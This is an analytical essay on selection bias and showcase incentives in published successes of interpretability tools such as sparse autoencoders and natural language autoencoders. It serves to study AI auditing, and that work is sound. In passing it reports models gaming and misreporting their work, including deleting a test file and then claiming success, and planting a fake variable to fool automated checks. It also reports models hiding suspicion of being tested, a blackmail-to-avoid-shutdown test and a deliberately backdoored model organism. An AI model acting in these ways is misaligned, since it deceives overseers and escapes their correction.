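# Selection bias and showcase incentives in published successes of AI alignment tools

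## What a success story claims and why it is hard to check

An alignment tool is a method for finding, explaining or fixing unwanted behaviour in an AI model. Companies that build large language models, such as Claude, use these tools on models they have deployed or are about to deploy. They also publish cases in which a tool appears to have worked. In a typical case, a model did something odd, somebody applied the tool, and its output pointed to an explanation. Such a story may be accurate in every detail and still give readers a wrong idea of the tool. The people who built the tool usually pick the case, and they seldom count the attempts that led nowhere. Their employer has commercial and reputational reasons to show the tool working. The tool's explanation is also hard to check, because nobody knows the true explanation for most of what a deployed model does.

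Developers use such tools in the audit that precedes a model's release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports the tests done on its model Claude Opus 4.6, describes one such audit. Automated auditors went through thousands of transcripts, staff reported surprises from everyday use, and the company reviewed its training data. Outside testing was limited. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model for three working days. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, gave no formal assessment because the model's responses mentioned being tested so often that Apollo expected to learn little without much more work.

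Apollo's difficulty explains much of the interest in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would with real users, and may not say that it has noticed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, and that the company partly uses interpretability to compensate.

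### Four tools for reading a model's internals

As a language model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers, called activations, at each token (a word or part of one). These numbers encode much of what the model has computed from the text so far, but people cannot read them directly.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes an activation and returns a short list of active features, each with a strength and each meant to stand for one concept. Training rewards the SAE only for rebuilding the activation from a few features at a time, and it doesn't name the features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) explains that a person or another model names each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A name can therefore describe something that merely correlates with what the feature does.

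An attribution graph is a diagram that estimates which features contributed to one particular output in a transcript. In the Opus 4.6 audit, the team gave the model a calculator rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491, and the model reported that the calculator had returned 491. According to the graph, the model had already computed an answer while reading the question, and that answer outweighed the calculator's.

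An activation oracle is a model that takes an activation from another model and a question about it, such as what language the text is in, and answers in words. Researchers train it on examples where they already know the answer from the text. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026), one weakness is that the question itself can suggest an answer.

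A natural language autoencoder (NLA) takes only an activation and returns a few snippets of English describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns the activation into text, and the other, the reconstructor, turns the text alone back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation ĥ close to the original h. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained, 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖², where h̄ is the average activation and E is the mean over many activations. Always guessing the average scores 0, a perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the NLAs for Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. A high score doesn't require the text to be true, or even to be English. The text is readable English because of an earlier round of training on summaries and a penalty for drifting away from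 that style.

### The language-switching case

During the training of Claude Opus 4.6, early versions sometimes answered prompts written entirely in English in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. Outside customers who tried early versions also saw this. In the example Anthropic printed, the model replied in Russian to a despairing message from a user who was drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room.

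The team applied a tool that turns activations into text to the words of this message. At "next", before any mention of vodka, the tool wrote that "the text opens with Russian". At "sitting", still before the vodka, it described a message in "broken English, likely translated from Russian". An SAE feature for Russia also became active at "next". In February 2026, Anthropic called the tool an activation oracle and promised to explain the tool's training later. However, the tool did not take questions as input and wrote free-form descriptions. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported the same case, with the same five languages, as a result obtained with NLAs.

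When the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, so the stereotype of the vodka-drinking Russian could not be the whole cause. The team then searched for language names in the tool's descriptions of five transcripts, one each for Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In all five, the language the model later switched to appeared in the descriptions long before the first foreign word of the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero.

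The team suspected the training data because the readings appeared before any plausible cue. One stage of training shows a model example prompts with the responses it should give. If somebody had translated foreign prompts into English but mistakenly left the responses in the original language, a model could learn to infer a user's "real" language from faint traces and answer in it. The team later found training data with this error.

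The February account of the switching does not mention training data, which was added to the explanation in May. Anthropic's announcement for general readers, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the case in two sentences and says NLAs helped researchers discover the data "that caused this". The technical paper more carefully treats the data as corroborating a hypothesis. Neither reports retraining the model without the faulty pairs to see whether the switching stops, which would have directly tested whether the data caused it.

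### Three claims in one story

A reader can take three different claims away from this case:

- The reading is true: the model did take the user for a native speaker of Russian.
- The investigators needed the tool to find this out.
- The tool will usually do as well on other puzzles.

The case provides fairly good evidence, mainly for the truth of the reading. The SAE feature came from a separately trained tool, and the champagne swap tested the model's behaviour. We generally give the most weight to evidence like the faulty data, because the hypothesis predicted something outside the model that might not have been found.

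Training on mismatched pairs could also produce a model that prepares to write Russian in response to certain phrases, without representing anything about the user. An activation that encoded "the reply will be in Russian" might well yield similar descriptions. Šekrst and Geld raise this problem about another experiment in the NLA paper, in which researchers edited a description so that even numbers brought a penalty instead of a reward, and the model's choice of numbers changed. They accept that the internal state affected the choice, but leave open whether it was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards a certain output, since all of these would respond to the edit in the same way. The model switched language in all five transcripts, and neither account gives readings for similar English prompts that received English replies, so it is unclear how often the tool's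 output names a foreign language when no switch follows.

The case provides almost no evidence on whether the investigators needed the tool. Someone who saw English prompts with Russian answers might have suspected mismatched training pairs immediately, and researchers can test this by giving new readers only the transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that it is hard to imagine what question would have led an ordinary activation oracle to the same observation. That is a reason to prefer an NLA to an oracle, but it doesn't show how far a person would have got with the transcripts and a search through the training data. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, concede that most case studies in system cards lack a comparison with someone who reads only the transcript, and that without one it is generally impossible to tell how much evidence the tool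 added. Their concession carries some weight because three of the four authors also worked on the NLA paper.

Five transcripts of one odd behaviour count as only one solved puzzle when judging how well the tool usually performs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present their case studies to familiarise readers with NLA output, and they neither give nor claim a success rate. But readers who remember a striking story will tend to infer one from it.

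### Ground truth, and where it exists

Ground truth is the independently known right answer used to check a tool's output. It is easy to get for some of what an NLA produces. If a description attributes a phrase to the input text, for example, anyone can check whether the phrase is there. NLAs do rather badly on such claims. For a rhyme about a carrot, one description quoted a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training. Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true.

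The transcript does not show what the model believed about the user, and the developer, despite having a record of every activation, has no way to translate those activations into beliefs. This is a general problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes how researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they judge explanations by proxy measures. These measures rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models.

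For NLAs the substitute is the reconstruction score, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) identifies as the main criterion that users of NLAs apply. Šekrst and Geld show why it is a poor measure of truth. A description might have two parts, one naming the vocabulary that distinguishes the state, apologetic words such as "sorry", and the other adding that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part may be all that the reconstructor needs to locate the activation. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with a falsehood that leaves the rebuilt activation in nearly the same place, would then hardly change the score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that removing single true claims from descriptions hurt reconstruction more than removing single false ones, but the trend was noisy. Their experiment also covered only claims about the input text, which a reader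 can check directly against that text.

Experiments on the model itself provide stronger evidence. Anyone who can run a production model can edit a prompt, run it again and learn for certain what the model does with the new version, as the team did with the champagne. This settles claims about behaviour but helps less with claims about what the model believed. Karvonen and colleagues note that it is often difficult to design an edit that changes only the suspected cause.

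Researchers can check a tool's findings against a known answer by testing it on a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known flaw. The NLA paper uses one based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller Anthropic model. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They then taught it to act on 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide why. The paper tested the NLA in an auditing game, in which AI agents who were not told the planted flaw won if they found the common root of the odd behaviours. Agents with an NLA won more often than agents without one, but they still won fewer than half of their runs when they had no access to the training data.

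An auditing game can show that a tool found a real flaw, because researchers planted the flaw beforehand. It does not show how well the tool would find flaws that nobody planted, and Anthropic itself calls the game a toy model of misalignment. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) adds more tests with known answers, including catching a silent fabrication and telling whether a hint misled a model. All scores rose early in the training of the natural language autoencoder (NLA), but longer training could lower some of them, so progress on the training objective is not necessarily progress in auditing.

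### What to ask of a success story

The number of tries is how many times people used the tool, including the times they did not report. For the language switching, the published count is five transcripts, and the story doesn't give the number of other puzzles on which the team used the tool. Selection bias is the error that arises when someone chooses which cases to show for a reason connected with the result. Suppose a team ran its tool on forty puzzling behaviours and wrote up the four where the output helped. All four write-ups could be true, but a reader who saw only those would still greatly overestimate how well the tool works.

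The baseline is what an investigator achieves without the tool, in this case someone with the same transcripts and the same access to the training data. Uplift is the tool's improvement over that baseline. However accurate the readings about Russian were, the uplift was small if that investigator would have found the mismatched pairs in an afternoon, and large if they would have missed them even after months of searching.

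A reader of any success story can begin by asking who picked the case and from what set of cases. What happened to the attempts that failed or found nothing new? How many attempts were there in total, and how much can one success prove if nobody reports that number? Would a competent person without the tool have reached the same conclusion? How did the tool perform in later tests where the answer was known? What did the publisher stand to gain by showing the case, and does the publisher claim more for safety than the work supports? What would the publisher have to report for an outsider to answer these questions?

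## How a success story gets chosen

Before a success story reaches readers, researchers choose which behaviour to investigate, which transcripts to run the tool on, which part of the model to read, which readings to believe, which findings to publish and which to announce. Nearly all of these choices favour cases in which the tool's output is clear and striking, though most are sensible and a researcher can make all of them without meaning to mislead.

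### Choosing the behaviour and the transcript

Audits tend to start from behaviour that already looks odd. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the team studied the rigged calculator case because automated auditing had shown that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored tool results. This is a reasonable way to spend effort, but an alignment tool's record on behaviour someone had already noticed may be a poor guide to how it would perform on flaws that leave no visible trace. Finding such flaws is a large part of why developers want these tools.

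Some cases are inherited from earlier papers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Claude Haiku 3.5. Given the first line of a couplet about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model ended the second line with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the ending. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used the same couplet to introduce NLAs, on Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's announcement used it as its first example. Testing a new tool on a known result is good practice, but it meant that the announcement's first example was a poem in which the older tool had already found features for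 planned words.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners in April 2026, describes a much larger search. Staff listed concepts that worried them, including deception, distress and reward hacking (gaming the measure that scores a task), and found matching SAE features. They added notable features from transcripts they had already studied. They then sampled transcripts from training at intervals and flagged any in which a feature's highest activation reached the top 1% of a reference set. A Claude-based pipeline grouped the flagged transcripts into clusters. Staff discarded clusters in which the feature had fired for an uninteresting reason, such as the model only reading about deception, and reviewed the most concerning of the rest by hand.

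Anthropic publishes three of the resulting episodes. In one, the model searched the file system for information on how its task would be scored and eventually found the grading criteria, while a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" was active. The transcript would not have been selected without that feature's activity, so the activity isn't separate evidence of manipulation. A top-1% threshold also flags some transcripts however well the model behaves. Among 10,000 transcripts that resemble the reference set, each feature will flag about 100. The evidence for this story is the transcript itself, where the model's commands show it looking for the grading files.

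### Choosing where to read

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which produces an activation at every token. An NLA reads only one layer, so researchers must choose it before training. For the auditing game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer just before the model's midpoint. Lindsey and colleagues had found a feature there for the biases of reward models, which were the subject of the planted flaw. To check that the NLA could detect the flaw, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the token that opens the assistant's turn, where Lindsey and colleagues had often seen such features.

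NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not produce terms about reward models. They often named particular biases, but not the common cause that the agents had to find, so an NLA at this later layer would presumably have helped the agents much less. Someone auditing a production model for an unknown flaw has no earlier paper to guide the choice of layer. The Opus 4.6 NLA whose scores the team tracked during training is also at the two-thirds depth, which may or may not be suitable for finding the next flaw in that model.

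The choice of layer also mattered for the couplet. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the NLA's description at the line break and had the reconstructor turn the edited text into an activation. When they put this activation into Haiku 3.5, at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning, the model consistently ended the line with "mouse". The same replacement had no effect on Opus 4.6, so the team had to push the original activation in the direction of the edit. This worked about half the time and sometimes produced endings such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

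Researchers must choose tokens too. An NLA produces about 500 tokens of description for each activation, and the team calls it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. A thousand-token reply would yield half a million tokens of description, the length of several novels. The verbalizer also samples its wording, so reading the same activation twice gives two different texts. With that much material, somebody looking for a striking phrase has a fair chance of finding one. The paper opens with excerpts its authors curated and highlighted, followed by longer walkthroughs.

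Readers also rarely see how prompts and settings were chosen. In the experiment where researchers edited "reward" to "penalty", the model had first given even numbers to a user who asked for odd ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this behaviour changed with small details of the prompt, including the size of the promised reward. The experiment also does not appear to replicate through the public version of the model.

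### Choosing which readings to believe

In the calculator case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the wrong report, not at earlier tokens. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive anyone. This fits Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' preference for themes and recurring claims. But that preference doesn't specify how many tokens are enough or what counts as a theme, so two careful people could interpret the same descriptions differently.

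Researchers often use a second tool to settle such doubts. Its value depends on what they do when the two tools disagree. In one episode Anthropic describes, Mythos Preview had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions of its activations referred to grading on about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". SAE features suggested awareness of breaking a rule, but none concerned a grader. Anthropic trusted the descriptions because they mentioned grading so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the relevant feature.

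That may well be right, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the disagreement. But in the language-switching case, an SAE feature for Russia counted as support for the NLA. If a matching feature counts in favour of a reading and a missing feature counts against the SAE, then consulting the SAE can only make researchers more confident in the reading.

Agreement between tools can also be the reason for choosing a case. The same system card gives four examples in which the model seemed to suspect a test without saying so. Anthropic chose cases that both the verbalizer and a probe had flagged. The probe was a direction in activation space that the team computed by comparing prompts that mention a test with prompts that don't. It was noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The cut-off was the probe's top 5%, so about 5 in every 100 cases flagged by the verbalizer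 would have passed it even if the two tools had been unrelated. The agreement in these four cases is therefore weaker support than it would have been if the team had chosen the cases before consulting the probe.

### One prompt in four

Developers rarely say how often a tool produced nothing worth publishing. Lindsey and colleagues are an exception. They report that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and they describe their examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample". In their limitations section, they add that "there are many other cases where our methods fell short" and they could not satisfactorily describe how the model produced the behaviour.

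Some of these failures come from how the team builds a graph. The team replaces part of the model with an approximate copy made of 30 million features. Wherever the copy departs from the original, the graph contains an error node, which nobody can interpret. The copy also uses the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, and these are treated as fixed. A graph therefore cannot explain why the model drew on one word and not another. When a behaviour depends mostly on the errors or on the attention patterns, the graph will explain little of it.

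The one-in-four figure is the team's impression. They say the rate is difficult to quantify precisely, and they judged for themselves which results were satisfying. The figure also covers only prompts that interpretability researchers thought worth trying, which are unlikely to resemble ordinary use. It applies to one model and to the method as it stood in March 2025. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since replicated and extended the method, so the rate today could be quite different. We still think the figure is the most useful number in the paper for judging the tool, because it implies about three disappointing graphs for each good one.

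The three-quarters of graphs that disappointed are unlikely to be a random sample. The method works best when a few features with recognisable meanings account for most of the computation, so the published cases overrepresent that kind of computation and may make the model look simpler than it is. This bias is hard to correct for. With the poems, for example, when the researchers found no features for planned words, they could not tell whether the model had not planned or the tool had missed the plan.

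Trying another prompt also takes fairly little time. When the method works, a trained person can often see the key mechanism in under ten minutes and the overall picture within an hour or two. A team can therefore look at many graphs for each one it writes up, and the more it looks at, the more impressive the best few will be.

To reduce bias, Lindsey and colleagues tried to choose each case before running its validation experiments, in which they suppress a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts. This order stops researchers from picking cases because the experiments came out well, as long as they also publish the chosen cases that fail. It cannot correct for picking cases because their graphs made sense, since researchers have to make sense of a graph before they have a hypothesis to validate.

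### Rules and totals in a system card

Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview presents thirteen cases in its chapter on the model's internals. It explains how the team chose the cases in some groups.

| Group of cases | How the team chose them | Cases shown | Total they came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes from monitoring of training | Top-1% feature activation, automated filtering, then review by hand | 3 | "many more" |
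| Overly aggressive actions | As "representative" of the tendency | 2 | Not given |
| Covering up wrongdoing | From internal coding sessions, no further rule | 2 | "a few rare cases" |
| Unspoken suspicion of a test | Flagged by both the verbalizer and the probe | 4 | Not given |
| Unspoken reasoning about a grader | No rule given | 2 | Not given, but "rare" |

The monitoring pipeline has the most detailed rule, but a reader still can't tell how well it worked. Anthropic doesn't report how many transcripts it sampled, how many the features flagged, or how many of those were harmless. If staff found a serious problem in every second transcript they opened, the pipeline is an excellent monitor. If they had to open several hundred to find three, reading transcripts at random might have done nearly as well. Anthropic offers the three episodes as evidence that this kind of monitoring "can be a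 useful tool", which would be true in both cases.

The same chapter shows that totals are not hard to give. Anthropic reported that 83.0% of turns in its automated audits showed no sign that the model suspected a test, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some form of suspicion. As a control, it examined 465 transcripts of staff using the model for coding and found suspicion in seven of the model's approximately 2,700 turns. Readers can use these totals to compare the tool's output on tests with its output on real work, which they cannot do with the four illustrated examples.

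Selection also affects the experiments in that chapter. The team amplified or suppressed the model's internal representations to find out what drives destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. It tried "a large panel" of candidates and reports three groups with reliable effects. The more candidates a team tries, the more will appear to work by luck, but Anthropic doesn't give the size of the panel. The team did find a matching pattern in transcripts where it had not interfered with the model, which makes luck a less likely explanation. The experiments used early versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic warns that the final model may behave differently.

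### From technical paper to announcement

The steps after publication are easier to follow because the documents are public. In one of the two cases about a grader, Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and put an unused variable, "No_macro_used=True", at the top of its script. In the system card, Anthropic called this an apparent attempt to fool automated checks and quoted descriptions of the activations that mention a trick. Anthropic also said that the phenomenon was rare, that the chapter's analyses used early versions of the model, and that nobody had tested whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model did. A month later, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wrote that NLAs had "surfaced evidence" of such reasoning. The same day, Anthropic announced that NLAs "revealed Claude was internally thinking about how to avoid detection".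 The announcement omits the system card's three qualifications.

The announcement treats suspicion of being tested in much the same way. Its main example is a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In the transcript shown, the model doesn't mention a test, but the NLA's output mentions "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". In the paper, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that on this test their NLA measure detected suspicion less often than a grader who read what the model had written. They had applied the NLA to only fifty tokens of each response, which usually didn't include the short passage where the model expressed suspicion. The announcement includes the transcript in which the NLA found something extra but leaves out the overall result.

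The announcement also says that, according to NLAs, Claude "is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems" in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. To get this number, the researchers read the NLA descriptions of fifty random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They call this rule arbitrary and warn against reading the result as the model's actual degree of belief. The percentage also depends on how many tokens are read. If each description has the same independent chance *p* of mentioning an evaluation, the share of transcripts that count is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *n* is the number of tokens read. A *p* of just 0.6% gives 26% with fifty tokens, about 6% with ten, and about 70% with two hundred.

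Real mentions probably cluster, so the true figures would differ, but the percentage depends heavily on a number the researchers chose. The comparison with ordinary use is much more reliable. The announcement reports a figure of under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai, and a difference that large is hard to explain by the counting rule.

The announcement prominently warns that NLA explanations can be wrong and that errors about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than errors about the text. It leaves out the warning about percentages and the dependence on layer. Omitting the dependence on layer affects its figures for the auditing game, in which auditors with an NLA but no training data found the hidden motive 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% for auditors without an NLA. The announcement doesn't mention that earlier work on a model with the same flaw had guided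 the choice of layer.

Outside coverage can leave out more of a paper's caveats. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the announcement, criticizes the announcement because it "skips three structural problems that the paper itself acknowledges". Yet the post repeats the 26% figure in its opening lines and treats it as a measure of what the model thinks, concluding that "Claude is thinking it is being tested" at a rate that doesn't show in Claude's words.

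Developers can publish an unwelcome result but give it little prominence. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that, in tests by the UK's AI institute, Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic included this result in the card, but in Simula's view did so quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation and considers the pattern industry-wide.

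### What a chosen example is good for

Researchers have good reasons to choose their examples. Hardly anyone could tell from the definition of an NLA that its output mixes plausible themes with invented quotations, and a few clear cases show this quickly. A chosen case can also prove that something is possible. Lindsey and colleagues had expected Haiku 3.5 to improvise its rhymes, picking a suitable word only when it reached the end of the line. One poem in which it demonstrably planned ahead refutes the view that such models never do, no matter how many other poems the team looked at first. The team calls its examples "existence proofs" for this reason, and says that it suspects similar mechanisms elsewhere but can't guarantee them.

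They also argue, more ambitiously, that case studies are ultimately the best test of a method, just as the discoveries made with a microscope are the best test of the microscope. We find this only partly convincing, because a microscope's owner can examine any specimen, including ones its maker never thought of. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have made something similar possible by releasing NLAs for several open models, which anyone can try on their own text. For the production models in the best-known stories, outsiders have only the examples that Anthropic selected.

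Researchers complained about hand-picked examples before any of these tools existed. In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) surveyed more than 300 works on interpretability and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They accept that a showcased success can illustrate a method or provide a specific insight, but they object to judging methods by their best performance. They think this leads people to overestimate the methods and pushes the field towards methods that can explain only simple processes. They want researchers to test methods on tasks drawn at random or picked by an adversary, and to say explicitly when a method succeeds only in limited cases. Reporting the one-in-four figure meets that last request.

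An existence proof also has to be true of the case it describes, and choosing that case from a large pool makes this less certain. If a tool produces thousands of descriptions and some are false, a few of the false ones will be striking, and people notice those. The evidence for the rabbit couplet is fairly strong because the team changed the model's internal state and the rhyme changed with it. The evidence for the macro case is weaker. The misleading variable is visible in the script, but the claim that the model was privately thinking about a grader rests on what the tools reported, and no experiment showed that such thoughts affected the script.

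Chosen successes are least informative about what a tool would miss. Lindsey and colleagues say they may "get lucky" and catch some problems, but that their method would very likely miss important ones. If they used it to examine a model and found nothing wrong, they would see that as only a very modest reason to think the model is safe.

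## Why failures and uninformative runs go unreported

Hardly any team reports how often its tool succeeds, as Lindsey and colleagues did with their figure of one prompt in four. Teams leave out several kinds of attempts, and each kind of omission gives readers a different false impression of the tool.

### Four kinds of missing result

Sometimes the tool gives a wrong reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an activation oracle and asked it why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks as it did. Its answer was an invented theory about memorable brand names. The error was easy to catch because the theory had nothing to do with locks. If a wrong reading sounds plausible, the team may not notice the mistake and may even publish it as a success. When wrong readings go unreported, the tool looks more accurate than it is.

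Sometimes the tool finds nothing useful. In the auditing game, the SAE had features for single biases, such as the bias for chocolate in recipes, but none for their shared cause, which the agents had to find. Readers who never hear of such runs will overestimate how much the tool catches.

The tool may also repeat what the transcript already shows. NLA descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) describes a similar problem with oracles, which learn mostly by predicting the words near an activation. An oracle can therefore answer a question by paraphrasing those words, and this explained many of the oracles' apparent successes. Such a run looks like a success until somebody compares the answer with the transcript, and leaving the run out of a report hides how little the tool adds.

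Finally, researchers leave some work unfinished. Someone might try a tool for a week, get muddled output and move on to another project. They may have nothing to report except that the tool was hard to use, which would be useful to the next person thinking of trying it.

### When a tool finds nothing

Suppose a team applies an NLA to a hundred transcripts from a production model and sees no sign of deception in the descriptions. Either the model wasn't deceptive or the tool missed the deception. To tell which is more likely, the team would need to know how often the tool misses deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack the examples to measure this, because they can't confidently label a model's behaviour as deceptive or honest. They consider several ways around the problem and find them valuable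 but probably insufficient.

How reassuring an empty run should be depends heavily on the tool's miss rate. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having some flaw, and the tool never raises a false alarm. If the tool catches 90% of such flaws, an empty run lowers the chance to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.80), or about 2%. If it catches only 20%, the chance falls to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.80), or about 17%, which is barely below the original 20%. The output is the same in both cases, so an author who doesn't know the catch rate could honestly report only that the run was either very reassuring or almost worthless.

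Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, tentatively sorts failed studies into those with a flawed method, those where a sound experiment found no effect, and those where nobody can tell which happened. Lee thinks a sound experiment that finds no effect is almost always informative. A large clinical trial can produce such a result because doctors can see whether the patients recovered. For most runs on production models that find nothing, nobody can tell whether the method was flawed or there was no effect to find.

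A miss can also have many causes. The researchers may have read the wrong layer or tokens, or the information may be in a form that the model cannot put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. A model may be unable to describe its own trigger even when other tools can detect it. The cause can be hard to find even in tests with known answers. On a classification test, the score of the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86% over training. The team suggests that the activation may not have contained the missing information, the test may have been noisy, or the information may have been hard to verbalise.

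A positive reading gives researchers something to check. When the NLA's description mentioned Russian, the team could look for faulty training data. An empty description suggests no next step except trying other layers and tokens until they find something.

The NLA paper contains a good example of an ambiguous negative result. On six of nine alignment tests, Opus 4.6 almost never wrote that it suspected a test, and the NLA's descriptions almost never mentioned such suspicion either. This is reassuring if the NLA would have detected any suspicion, but those six tests can't show whether it would have.

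### The miss in the blackmail test

Researchers can tell that a tool missed something only when they have other evidence that it was there. In the blackmail test, some of that evidence came from the transcripts, where Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote down its suspicion. The NLA measure was still lower than the count based on what the model wrote.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call this surprising and attribute it mainly to sampling only fifty tokens from a response of several thousand. Sampling so few tokens could explain part of it. If the passage that voices suspicion makes up 1% of the response, fifty random tokens will miss it entirely about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.6).

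However, the team also found no mention of suspicion in the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to the passage. Perhaps the model represented its suspicion only while writing it down, or perhaps the NLA missed a suspicion that was present in the neighbouring activations. Reading more tokens would help in the first case but not necessarily in the second. The team says its measure apparently underestimated the model's awareness, and leaves the relation between the two measures to future work.

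This miss deserves more weight than one result in sixteen usually would, because the blackmail test was the only evaluation with much written suspicion to check the NLA against. In no other evaluation did the model voice suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. The NLA measure exceeded 5% on ten of the sixteen, and on seven of those ten the model voiced no suspicion at all. In those seven, the NLA may well have found something that the transcripts did not contain, which is what the tool is for. But where the model writes nothing about a test, a reader of the transcripts cannot tell whether the NLA missed anything.

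The result probably reached readers because the team applied both measures to every evaluation and reported them side by side, so omitting the blackmail result would have left an obvious gap. If a researcher reads one puzzling transcript with an NLA, learns nothing and doesn't report it, readers are unlikely to notice the omission.

### Ordinary reasons for not publishing

Scientists in every field leave some results unpublished. Around the start of 2025, the scientific publisher Springer Nature surveyed 11,069 researchers about null results, meaning results that do not confirm the hypothesis. *Challenges in publishing null results in a journal* reports the answers of 1,489 researchers who had null results and thought it important to share them, but had not tried to.

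| Concern about publishing a null result | Share of the 1,489 |
|---|---|
| Journals are unlikely to accept it | 69% |
| Not knowing which journal to send it to | 52% |
| Fewer citations | 35% |
| No incentive to share it | 32% |
| Co-authors or research group would not want to | 25% |
| Peers may think less of the author | 21% |
| Too time-consuming | 20% |
| Embarrassment, or feeling like a failure | 16% |
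| Harm to the author's career | 13% |

A further 9% said that their institution or funder did not permit it, and AI companies can likewise withhold approval.

Those who did submit null results fared better than these fears suggest. *The benefits of sharing null results* reports that, of 2,119 researchers who had submitted a paper based mostly on null results to a journal, 58% said their latest one was accepted. Of the 1,228 with an accepted paper, 6% reported harm to their career and 20% reported a benefit. Researchers probably submit their most solid null results, so the rest might do worse. The respondents were volunteers from one publisher's audience, and only about 4% worked in industry, so the survey can suggest common motives but does not measure AI laboratories.

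A study with a complete list of experiments gives firmer evidence that researchers themselves hold results back. *Why Null Results Rarely See the Light of Day* (Mervis, 2014) reports that a Stanford team followed 221 survey experiments run through a single American funding programme. Researchers wrote up 96% of the strong results and published 62%, but they never wrote up almost two-thirds of the null results and published only 21%. By these figures, about 60% of the null results that researchers wrote up were published, compared with about 65% of the strong ones, so most of the difference arose before any editor saw a paper.

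AI researchers can post a paper or blog entry online for free, which should make it easier to find a place to publish, but a post that earns little credit still takes time to write. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that their field rewards new methods and gives too little credit for showing that a method is useful in practice. Reviewers may accept a paper for its novelty alone and dismiss a practical trial as "merely engineering". Orgad and colleagues also say that interpretability has no agreed signal of success, whereas new methods elsewhere in machine learning normally have to improve on an established benchmark.

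This claim comes from a position paper, so it is informed opinion rather than a count. If it is right, some failures are missing because nobody ran the trial that could have produced them. A team that can publish a new tool with a few attractive examples has little reason to spend another three months testing whether the tool works better than reading the transcript.

Researchers may also doubt that they used the tool properly. *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, an earlier post on the oracle study, reports that its authors struggled to get much use out of oracles on safety-relevant tasks, but that they may have been "evaluating them wrong or using them for the wrong things". Anyone who reports that a tool failed risks being told that they misused it, often by people who know the tool better. Someone new to the field could easily conclude that the fault was their own and leave the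 failure unreported.

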